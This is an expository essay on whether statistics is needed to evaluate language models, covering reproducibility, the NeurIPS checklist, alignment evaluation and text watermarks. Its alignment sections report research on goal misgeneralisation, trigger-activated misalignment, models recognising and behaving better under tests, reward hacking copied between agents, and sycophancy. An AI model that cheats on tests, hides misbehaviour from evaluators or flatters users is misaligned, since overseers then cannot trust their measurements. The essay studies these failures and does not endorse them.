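Recht takes his explanation of the field's progress from the Stanford statistician David Donoho. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), Donoho argues that machine learning sped up because three practices matured together. Researchers share data, share code that lets others rerun the complete workflow, and compete in challenges, each with a public dataset, a defined task, a numerical measure of performance and a leaderboard. Donoho calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility" when a researcher can fetch everything with a line of code and rerun another group's experiment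 within minutes.

Donoho explains why shared data, shared code and a common challenge all matter by describing what happens when one is missing. Without a challenge, people have data and code but no common task, as in exploratory data analysis. Without shared code, entrants learn who won but can't build on the winning method, as happened in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings. Much clinical research lacks shared data, so outsiders can't run anything. With all three, researchers copy the best entry, change something and resubmit, so good ideas spread quickly.

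The practice also changes what researchers claim in a paper. Donoho describes them as reporting what a specific workflow does on a specific public dataset, by a specific measure, using public code. He calls the resulting literature "simply, true" because it amounts to a record of code executions. Such narrow claims need little inference, since they only describe what happened.

Donoho's evidence for the cause of the speed-up is mostly historical. Fields with all three practices, such as language processing and protein structure prediction, moved faster than fields with two. But the fields also differ in other ways, including the billions of dollars companies spent on deep learning. His better evidence comes from earlier decades, when challenges brought large improvements in speech, fingerprint and face recognition with quite different technologies. He allows that a challenge can be so close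 that random tweaks win by chance. He relies on other researchers to notice when this happens, whereas a statistician would also calculate how often to expect it.

Statisticians can use challenges to compare methods of inference too. Donoho describes one in which Stephen Ruberg and colleagues asked entrants to find the subgroups of patients who differ in a clinical trial. The organisers simulated the data, so they knew the right answer. More than 100 competitors took part, and the first prize was $30,000.

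Robustness has been harder. *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms; division of labor* (2023), a blog discussion of Donoho's essay, describes a graph that tracked advances in robustness on shared image benchmarks paper by paper. Yet people could still easily trick language models into producing toxic text or changing an answer after a trivial rewording. Leaderboards reward a better average on a fixed set of inputs, so a model can rank high and still fail on the single input an attacker needs.

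### What Breiman and Sutton settle

Both sides can find support in two older essays. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman divided his field into a data modelling culture and an algorithmic one. Data modellers assume that a specific random process produced the data, such as a straight line plus noise, and draw conclusions from its estimated parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for a function that predicts well on data they held back. Breiman put 98 per cent of statisticians in the first culture and thought it had led them to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions.

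Recht sees machine learning as the triumph of the algorithmic culture, and statistical rules for machine learning papers as an attempt by the data modellers to strangle it. Yet Breiman was a statistician writing in a statistics journal, and he wanted his colleagues to use more tools. Su's premise that language models will stay black boxes is close to where Breiman's algorithmic modellers start, but Su's remedy of fitting an approximate model to the box's behaviour owes more to the data modellers.

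In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Builders can take this as a warning against theory, but statisticians can point to his example of speech recognition, where statistical models that did more computation beat systems based on expert knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

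Donoho, whose account of progress Recht adopts, rejects Sutton's lesson. He objects that performance improves very slowly as models grow, and that ideas have often made computations practical. For example, the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, needs a number of steps proportional to n log n instead of n². For a million data points, that is roughly 50,000 times fewer steps.

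Donoho also predicted in 2023 that training costs could not rise another hundredfold and that the closed laboratories' lead would probably be temporary. Three years later, the strongest models are still closed, and the best models with public weights are some months behind. Sharing has spread advances quickly but has not removed the lead, which matters because building and comparing in the open depends on access to models.

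### The NeurIPS checklist

One concrete subject of the dispute was the checklist for authors that NeurIPS introduced in 2021, which built on an earlier reproducibility checklist and on statements about social impact. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), that year's programme chairs, wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they wanted to place "minimal burden" on authors. They told reviewers not to punish honest answers of "no". They also hoped later chairs would keep improving the list, and later chairs added to it, particularly on statistics.

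| Year | What NeurIPS asked about error bars |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Whether authors reported them, for example across repeated runs with different random seeds |
| 2023 | The same, or other information about statistical significance |
| 2024 | Also what variation the bars capture, how authors calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error |
| 2026 | Almost word for word the same as in 2024 |

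By Recht's count in 2025, the whole checklist had reached 3,800 words, twice its original length. He called the new material a "weird obsession with statistics" and asked who benefits if someone who ran their code ten times properly accounts for a normal approximation.

Readers need to know what an error bar shows. If the scores from ten runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of their average is about 0.6, and an author could draw either as the bar. The standard deviation describes how much a single run varies, and the standard error describes how precisely the ten runs determine the average. NeurIPS guidance from 2024 asks authors to state which they used, which takes only a few words. Other parts of the guidance are harder to defend, such as the recommendation to report a "2-sigma" bar rather than a 96 per cent confidence interval when authors have not checked that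 their errors are normally distributed.

Recht's sharpest objection is that NeurIPS asks for these details without requiring code, which he blames on the companies that supply many of the papers and much of the money. He is right that code isn't required, since NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer in the guidelines posted for 2026.

But the conference does not require error bars either. The template from NeurIPS (2026) lets authors answer "no" with a reason, such as the cost of more runs, and gives more space to reproducing results than to error bars. Authors risk rejection without review if they leave out the checklist, but not if they leave out error bars. A separate track for evaluations and datasets comes closer to what Recht wants, since it requires code when the main contribution is something others will run, such as a benchmarking platform (NeurIPS, 2026).

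Recht jokes that the organisers called the checklist an experiment but had no control group. The criticism is fair, and the organisers could act on it, because NeurIPS (2026) already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing each year. It could give some authors the long guidance on error bars and others the single line from 2021, then see whose claims hold up better. Raff and Farris (2022) made a similar criticism of rules about code in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, objecting that conferences had begun asking reviewers whether authors attached code without studying whether this makes research more reproducible.

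### Replies from Hullman, Gelman and Su

Jessica Hullman thinks the demand for evidence follows from what authors claim, since they tend to imply that a new method is better in general and should replace earlier ones, and seldom say only that it beat an older one in a few settings. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, had already compared errors in machine learning with those in psychology, another field where researchers can no longer take some published claims at face value.

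Her point exposes a gap in the case for open comparison. Donoho's modest claims about one workflow on one dataset need little inference, but authors and readers want to know how the workflow will do on the next dataset. Rerunning the code confirms the original result but doesn't show whether it will hold on new data.

Recht endorsed a commenter's reply to Hullman that overgeneralising is itself a systematic error, and that precise error bars can hide it by making results look rigorous. This is a good argument against putting error bars on each benchmark score, but statisticians can also treat the benchmarks as the sample. Suppose a new method beats the old one on eight benchmarks out of ten. If the two methods were equally good and each benchmark were a coin toss, the new one would win at least eight times with probability 56/1,024, or about 5.5 per cent. That is modest evidence that the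 new method is better in general, however many questions each benchmark contains, and it is weaker still if the researchers chose benchmarks that suited their method.

Hullman does not think significance testing is the answer. She asked what critics of the checklist would do instead to make claims match the evidence, and Recht proposed open code, data and models. She later objected that he had misrepresented her by implying that she supported rules like those on the checklist.

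Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, called the checklist a bureaucratic nightmare in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*. But he rejected Recht's description of statistics as "a bunch of arbitrary rules", because a bad list of requirements is weak evidence about statistics. He thinks language models will keep succeeding without new statistical foundations but could still benefit from them. He read Recht as objecting to rules meant to speed up research, an objection that need not extend to rules about safety or public policy. Recht agreed that conferences should impose few mandates, and would keep only stronger norms about openness.

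Readers of Gelman's post also disagreed about how much statistics has contributed to modern language models. One argued that it contributed almost nothing beyond a shallow link to maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing parameters that make the data most probable. In reply, Gelman cited regularisation and logistic regression. Another reader pointed to Claude Shannon, who estimated simple language models and generated text from them in 1948. These examples show that probability modelling and estimation contributed to language models, but they don't contradict Recht's narrower claim that significance tests and error bars contributed little.

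Su replied to Gelman under the same post that by "need" he meant a prerequisite for using the models in certain ways. He said that a language model is valid for an application only if it meets criteria such as trustworthiness, and that deterministic checks can't establish this because the model's output is random, so people have to rely on statistical frameworks.

This claim is better than the one in his title because it concerns trusted use, not whether the models can exist, but it still goes a little too far. A proof checker can verify a single mathematical proof with certainty, even if a random process produced it. Statistics becomes necessary when someone makes a claim about answers that nobody has checked, and the guarantee then depends on how those answers relate to the checked ones. Recht could accept this and still say that most conference papers are about something else.

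### When the leading models are closed

Recht's remedy works best when a reader can rerun the whole experiment, which is usually impossible with the leading language models. An outsider can send prompts and record answers, but the company keeps the model's parameters and training data private and can change or withdraw the model at any time. Recht regards papers based on clever prompts for closed models as studies of proprietary software. He is only a little more hopeful about fine-tuning a model with public weights, because researchers still don't know what text its developer trained it on.

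Openness would remove some of the problems that statisticians now work on. Hullman noticed that several challenges in Su's paper arise because companies own the models, not because the models are too complex to understand. One is how to stop a competitor from training a smaller model on a large model's answers. Another is how the mix of training data affects a model's abilities, which is harder to study when the mix is secret.

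But a conference can demand openness only from people who submit papers, and Recht concedes that companies may stop publishing altogether. The public would still use their models and want to know how they behave. Suppose an outside tester suspects that an update has made a chatbot refuse more harmless requests. The tester's records show that it refused 40 of 500 random requests before the update, and it now refuses 55 of 500 new ones. The refusal rate has risen from 8 to 11 per cent, but the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points, so the rise could easily be chance. With 5,000 requests each time and the same rates, the margin would be about 1.1 points and the change would be clear.

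Recht rejects this kind of inference, but the tester has no substitute for it because nobody outside the company can rerun the old version. Recht's warning about systematic error applies equally here. The test requests may differ from what users send, or the company may have changed the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt but not the model.

With an open model, the tester could keep both versions, give them the same prompts and read the exact probabilities of their responses. That would be a large improvement, but the tester still would not know what users will ask next month. Few people could afford to repeat the training itself. Donoho put the annual cost for the largest models at hundreds of millions of dollars even in 2023.

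### Publishing refutations

Open code lets anyone check a claim, but someone has to do the checking and other researchers have to hear about it. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, including Donoho, (2025) argue that machine learning conferences handle this badly and should create a track for refutations and critiques. The largest conferences generally have no process for attaching corrections to published papers and can't compel authors to withdraw them.

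Some of their cases support Recht's diagnosis better than his remedy. In 2024 a group reported that a new training algorithm beat a standard one. Another researcher found that the group had tuned the standard one badly, a systematic error that error bars miss. He thought the community would not value a paper about it, so he described the problem only on Twitter. Deep reinforcement learning had common benchmarks, but they did not prevent years of apparent progress. A 2021 review of more than 16 prominent publications in the field, some of them six years old, concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements they were claimed to be.

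Rerunning code can also reproduce a mistake. In best-of-n sampling, software draws n responses from a language model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. OpenAI researchers gave a formula in 2020 for how far this moves the output from the original model, measured by the same KL distance that serves as the penalty in RLHF:

log n − (n − 1)/n

Others used the formula to study what happens when developers optimise a reward model too hard, but it gives only an upper bound. If a model always gives the same response, choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the true distance from the original model is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. Anyone who ran code that used the formula would have got the same wrong number. Later researchers found the error by mathematical analysis, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether it affected the earlier results.

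Some claims are too vague to test. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, complained that InstaHide, a method for protecting training data, was called private without a definition of privacy, so no attack could count as breaking it. Releasing the code would not have fixed this. The statistical habit of stating guarantees precisely, as in differential privacy, gives critics a specific claim to test.

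Schaeffer and colleagues want reviewing standards suited to critiques, a link from each refutation to the paper it criticises, and a chance for the original authors to respond. They admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal and that refutations can be wrong. For instance, the critics of one defence against adversarial attacks first reported that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

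NeurIPS has made some room for such work. Its evaluations and datasets track includes a category for auditing and stress-testing evaluations, and NeurIPS (2026) lets authors submit a main-track paper as a "negative result". The result must be surprising and matter to the field, and it needs deeper analysis than a report that an experiment didn't work. A researcher who runs the released code and finds that a published improvement disappears would still have to explain why.

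## The objection that alignment lies beyond what samples can show

Su wants better inference and Recht wants open code, but both judge a language model by its behavior in cases someone has examined. Many alignment researchers think this misses the failure that worries them most, in which a capable system behaves well wherever people look and badly elsewhere. If they are right, benchmark scores and theorems about samples have the same weakness, because the examined cases may differ from the ones that matter.

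### Two goals that fit the same data

In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it elsewhere. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues raised this worry early on in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Developers train a network by scoring its outputs, so if the network comes to pursue goals of its own, training favours any goal that leads to high scores on the training cases, including ones the developers never intended. In the worst case, a network that understood its situation would behave well during training to avoid being changed, and act differently afterwards.

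Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the basic effect in 2022 with the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping obstacles skilfully. Shah, Varma and colleagues collected similar cases in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In one, they prompted a language model with worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables before doing a sum. When a sum had no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?"

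The difficulty has a simple statistical form. Let A be the goal of reaching the coin, B the goal of reaching the end of the level, and D the training data. Both goals predict the same behaviour in every training level, so P(D | A) = P(D | B), and Bayes' rule gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B)

The data do not change the odds, and neither would a million more levels of the same kind. A few levels with the coin in a different place would change them. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of training levels made the failure much rarer. But someone has to think of moving the coin, and nobody can list every feature that happened to accompany good behaviour in a language model's training.

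Later experiments found the same problem in large language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the training examples contained flaws only alongside a trigger phrase, the model gave bad answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed them.

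In work published by Anthropic in 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had begun to misbehave in other ways too. Standard RLHF with chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent, using tools over many steps. Testing it on more chat prompts would have given a more precise estimate of its behaviour in chat, but not of its behaviour as an agent.

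### Tests that a model can recognise

A test may mislead even when its tasks are realistic, if the model can detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from evaluations. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

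Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies scored higher than its predecessors. They also found a flaw in this kind of measurement, which is that scores depend partly on which model wrote the transcript. This accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, enough to change how models rank. In one comparison, all the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it notices unprompted and acts on what it notices.

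A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has noticed that it is being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activations of six open models on pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The difference in activations defined a direction in each network. At the best layer, this direction separated real users' prompts from the questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the benchmark showed no sign of awareness. The users' prompts and the benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

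Developers now report on the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's testing. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models did that it was being tested.

The card for Mythos 5.2 goes further, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits. In 43 per cent of them, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the card gives little information about whether the awareness made behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Readers need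 that information to correct for the effect.

One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1 the same statement made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a much stronger cue than most tests contain.

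Suppose, for illustration, that a model cheats 34 per cent of the time in ordinary use and 7 per cent of the time when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80 per cent of tests. An audit would then find a rate of

0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34 = 12.4 per cent

This is little more than a third of the true rate. A larger audit would only put a narrower margin of error around 12.4.

### Agents that copy one another

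Most simple error bars assume that one case doesn't affect another, which may be false when agents work together. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct solution and fail, or report the fault.

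When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which a program labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison alone doesn't prove influence, because the agents who saw a cheat were working on problems where someone had already found one. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid wrote the record and changed one feature at a time. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent with gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 per cent with gpt-4.1. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

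For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and no submission carried a label. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

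A rough calculation shows why this matters for safety estimates. If four agents each cheat independently with probability 0.07, all four cheat about once in 42,000 tries. If instead each agent that hasn't cheated sees another agent's accepted cheat and copies it with probability 0.94, all four cheat about 21 per cent of the time. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this difference.

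The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. The instructions also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and were not told this.

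Influence is harder to establish outside a designed experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that apparently picked up bad behaviour from a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they learned there.

### What experiments and statistical tools can do

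All this evidence comes from samples, so the strongest version of the objection is hard to defend. Langosco and colleagues moved a coin, Li and colleagues varied who wrote a transcript, and Vaid changed a label. In each case, researchers with a specific suspicion could design a comparison to test it. A narrower objection still holds, because experiments can show that a failure happens but can't rule it out under conditions nobody has thought to create.

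Statisticians can also reweight a sample that differs from the target. If a kind of prompt makes up 2 per cent of a test but 10 per cent of real use, an analyst can give each such prompt a weight of five. This works only if the test contains every kind of prompt that matters. A model with fixed parameters has the same response probabilities for a given input whether a tester or a user sends it, so it can behave differently in tests only because the inputs differ. Reweighting cannot correct for features of real use that no test contains.

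One remedy is to test on real conversations. In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last response from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages and found that the earlier messages still carried traces of the model that wrote them. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the model under test. A developer has such conversations for its existing products but not for a new kind of use. Replaying a conversation is also easier than replaying an agent's actions in the world.

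For dependence, survey statisticians use the design effect. If cases come in groups of m, and the correlation between two members of a group is ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 256 agents in one group and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. But the analyst has to know the groups and estimate the correlation from several of them. An agent network that changes its connections, or a cheat that later agents inherit through shared memory, would need a different formula.

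### A wrong model that sustains itself

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use statistical theory to explain misalignment itself. They try to derive failures such as sycophancy from misspecification. Their framework, which comes from economics, describes an agent that fits a wrong model of the world to the results of its own actions, then chooses the action that is best according to that model. Each choice determines what data the agent sees next.

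In the sycophancy case, the agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them. Raters approve of the sycophantic reply with probability p_S and the honest one with probability p_H. The agent's model assumes, wrongly, that these two probabilities add up to one. If the agent is sycophantic in a share π of its replies, its best-fitting estimate of the approval rate for sycophancy is

θ = π · p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

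and it prefers sycophancy whenever θ exceeds 0.5.

Suppose raters approve of 80 per cent of honest replies and 60 per cent of sycophantic ones. An agent that is always sycophantic sees 60 per cent approval, infers that honesty would get only 40 per cent, and stays sycophantic. An agent that is always honest sees 80 per cent approval and stays honest. Both behaviours are stable, although honesty earns more approval. With a correct model, the agent would choose honesty whenever p_H > p_S. With the wrong model, honesty is the only stable behaviour if p_H > 0.5 > p_S, which is a much stricter condition. If both rates are below 0.5, the agent can switch between the two behaviours indefinitely. More data won't correct these problems, because the error is in the agent's model.

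The trap depends on letting the agent's own behaviour determine the sample, and the same formula suggests how to avoid it. If a developer instead collects equal numbers of honest and sycophantic replies, π is 0.5 and θ becomes (1 + p_S − p_H)/2. This is below 0.5 exactly when honesty gets more approval, so even the wrong model ranks the two replies correctly.

Xu and colleagues overstate their case when they call such failures "structural necessities". The failures follow from the assumption that the two approval rates add up to one, which need not hold for a reward model that scores each reply separately. The researchers report that experiments on six families of models reproduced the predicted patterns. But a model could produce these patterns for other reasons, so the match is only indirect evidence about how it represents approval.

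### Putting Bayesian inference inside the safety mechanism

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, wants to use statistical inference while a system is running to block dangerous actions before the system takes them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that several theories of the world may fit the available data but give different predictions about whether an action is harmful. Averaging these predictions can hide the harm predicted by a less probable theory that happens to be true. The proposed guardrail therefore uses the prediction of the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

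It ranks the theories by their posterior probabilities, meaning their probabilities given the data. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. It then blocks an action if any theory it has kept puts the probability of harm above a chosen limit. Let P(τ*) be the prior probability of the true theory, τ*, before any data. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment,

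true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

The proof works because data produced by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, the true theory stays among those kept, so the highest estimate among them is at least as high as the true theory's.

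Suppose there are three theories with equal priors, and δ is 5 per cent. Any α below about 1.7 per cent will do.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% |
| Second | 8% | 2% |
| Third | 2% | 60% |

The average probability of harm is about 1.5 per cent, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 5 per cent limit would allow the action. The third theory is still plausible enough to keep, so the cautious guardrail puts the risk at up to 60 per cent and blocks the action.

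This bound doesn't require independent observations, and it holds in a changing world if one of the theories describes how the world changes. It also offers a partial answer to goal misgeneralisation. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when it is recorded. As long as harm is recorded correctly, the data can't distinguish the two theories, just as they couldn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories, so it can block an action that would tamper with the record.

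A guardrail that is too cautious leaves an agent little it can do. In a toy test, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level counted as harm and ended the run. The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near zero, but when α was near one it blocked little and the agent often came to harm. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. The test had only 1,024 candidate theories, and a realistic system would need approximations whose errors the bound does not yet cover.

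The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among the candidates. An unsigned draft, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects that nobody can check this without already knowing that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to establish. The objection is sound. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior would still settle on the theories closest to the truth, but a theory can predict most observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm.

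### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

A guardrail of this kind will probably depend on a trained network to estimate probabilities, and that network might itself have learned a bad goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this possibility. They propose a predictor trained only to explain a fixed set of data, in which "someone claimed X" is kept separate from "X is true". Developers never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

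P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which few predictors would do by accident. The argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. Bengio and colleagues use the first argument to address the worry about a network with hidden goals, since such a network would also need to make coordinated errors.

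C is the weak point. Nobody rewarded the CoinRun agent for ignoring coins, but training still favoured a goal that ignored them, perhaps because "go right" was easier to learn. Training could similarly favour dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones. The paper argues that such accidental effects should be limited, but gives no measured value for C or R. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under the stated conditions in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and proposes experiments to test those conditions.

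The guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. It also covers only one predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave to future work whether the safety properties hold when several predictors interact.

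## Whether watermark tests with known error rates improve on heuristics

The safety guarantees that Bengio and colleagues propose depend on conditions that nobody can yet check. Guarantees for watermark detection are easier to check, because the developer creates the randomness they depend on. A text watermark is a pattern in a language model's word choices that readers can't see but someone with a secret key can test for. Google and Anthropic both use one, which makes watermark detection one of the parts of the statisticians' programme closest to everyday use.

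The main alternative to watermark tests is software that looks for habits of style. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "quietly", a word that AI models use more than one might expect. A developer can measure how often such a detector wrongly flags a sample of human essays, but the rate may differ for other writers. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that these detectors are fragile and biased against non-native English speakers.

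### How a key leaves a trace in text

In Su's formulation, a watermarked model picks its tokens using pseudorandom numbers that anyone with the key can recompute. The software computes these numbers by hashing the key and the last few tokens, and they look random to anyone without the key.

Li and colleagues test the null hypothesis that each token is independent of the numbers at its position, as it is when a person writes without the key. Their main example is the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 and OpenAI implemented internally. At each step the software gives every token w in the vocabulary its own number U_w, uniform between 0 and 1. If the model gives w the probability p_w, the software writes the token with the largest value of

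log(U_w) / p_w

which is also the token with the largest U_w^(1/p_w). Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The two values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the software writes "grey". After other words the numbers would be different, and over many such choices "overcast" would still appear 60 per cent of the time.

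The tester can't compute the likelihood of a text, because that requires the model's probabilities, which depend on a prompt the tester hasn't seen. Li and colleagues therefore use a pivot, a statistic whose distribution under the null hypothesis doesn't depend on those probabilities. Here the pivot Y is the number U belonging to the token that appears. Someone who doesn't know the key picks words independently of the numbers, so for human text Y is uniform between 0 and 1.

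In watermarked text Y tends to be higher. Ma (2026), in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, gives a short derivation. Suppose token w has the number r. It wins if every other token v has a number no higher than r^(p_v/p_w), and those chances multiply to r^(1/p_w − 1). Integrating up to r gives p_w · r^(1/p_w), and adding up the tokens gives

P(Y ≤ r) = Σ p_w · r^(1/p_w)

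At r = 1 each term equals p_w, so the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. With two equally likely tokens the sum is r², so Y falls below 0.5 only a quarter of the time. When one token is certain the sum is r, the same as for human text, so Y provides no evidence of the watermark.

### A test on 100 tokens

Aaronson suggested giving each token the score −log(1 − Y) and adding up the scores. The score is 0.7 when Y is 0.5 and 4.6 when Y is 0.99. Under the null hypothesis, each score has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the sum over 100 tokens has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The sum has a gamma distribution and exceeds 124.7 with a probability of 1 per cent. A tester who wants a Type I error rate of 1 per cent therefore reports a watermark when the sum is above 124.7.

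| Source of the 100 tokens | Mean of the sum | Chance of exceeding 124.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A person without the key | 100 | 1% |
| Watermarked, two equally likely tokens at each step | 150 | about 99% |
| Watermarked, probabilities of 95% and 5% at each step | 116 | about 23% |
| Watermarked, one certain token at each step | 100 | 1% |

The false-alarm rate is the same whatever the text is about, but the power depends heavily on how predictable the text is. With the 95/5 split, the average watermarked text falls below the threshold, and reaching 99 per cent power would take about 1,000 tokens. Anthropic gives the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* as a case where the watermark cannot affect the choice of word, because only one next word is right. Code generally contains less watermarking for the same reason.

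### Finding the best score

Any other score computed from Y would also have a known false-alarm rate, so Li and colleagues look for the one that misses the least watermarked text. If the token probabilities were known and constant, that score would be the likelihood ratio. Since these probabilities are unknown, Li and colleagues assume only that no token has a probability above 1 − Δ. For a long text of n tokens, the chance of missing the watermark shrinks roughly like e^(−Rn), and they choose the score that makes R as large as possible for the least favourable probabilities.

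The solution relies on a convexity argument. For any fixed r, the distribution function of Y is a convex function of the token probabilities, and a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed set. The corners are the distributions that pile as much probability as possible onto as few tokens as possible. With Δ = 0.05, the least favourable case is exactly the 95/5 split. The best score is the log-likelihood ratio between that case and the null, which for Δ up to one half is

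h(r) = log( r^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + r^((1−Δ)/Δ) )

Aaronson's score grows without limit as Y approaches 1, whereas this one never exceeds log 2. A few values of Y that happen to be close to 1 in a human text therefore affect the test less.

The optimal score improves modestly on Aaronson's. For the 95/5 split, the formulas in the paper give R = 0.0116 for the optimal score and 0.0105 for Aaronson's, so in long texts Aaronson's needs about 10 per cent more tokens for the same miss rate. Li and colleagues also compare Aaronson's score with a third, log Y. Aaronson's does better when the most probable token can have a probability above about 0.82, and log Y does better otherwise. The top token's probability exceeded 0.82 in 57 per cent of 4,997 predictions from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo.

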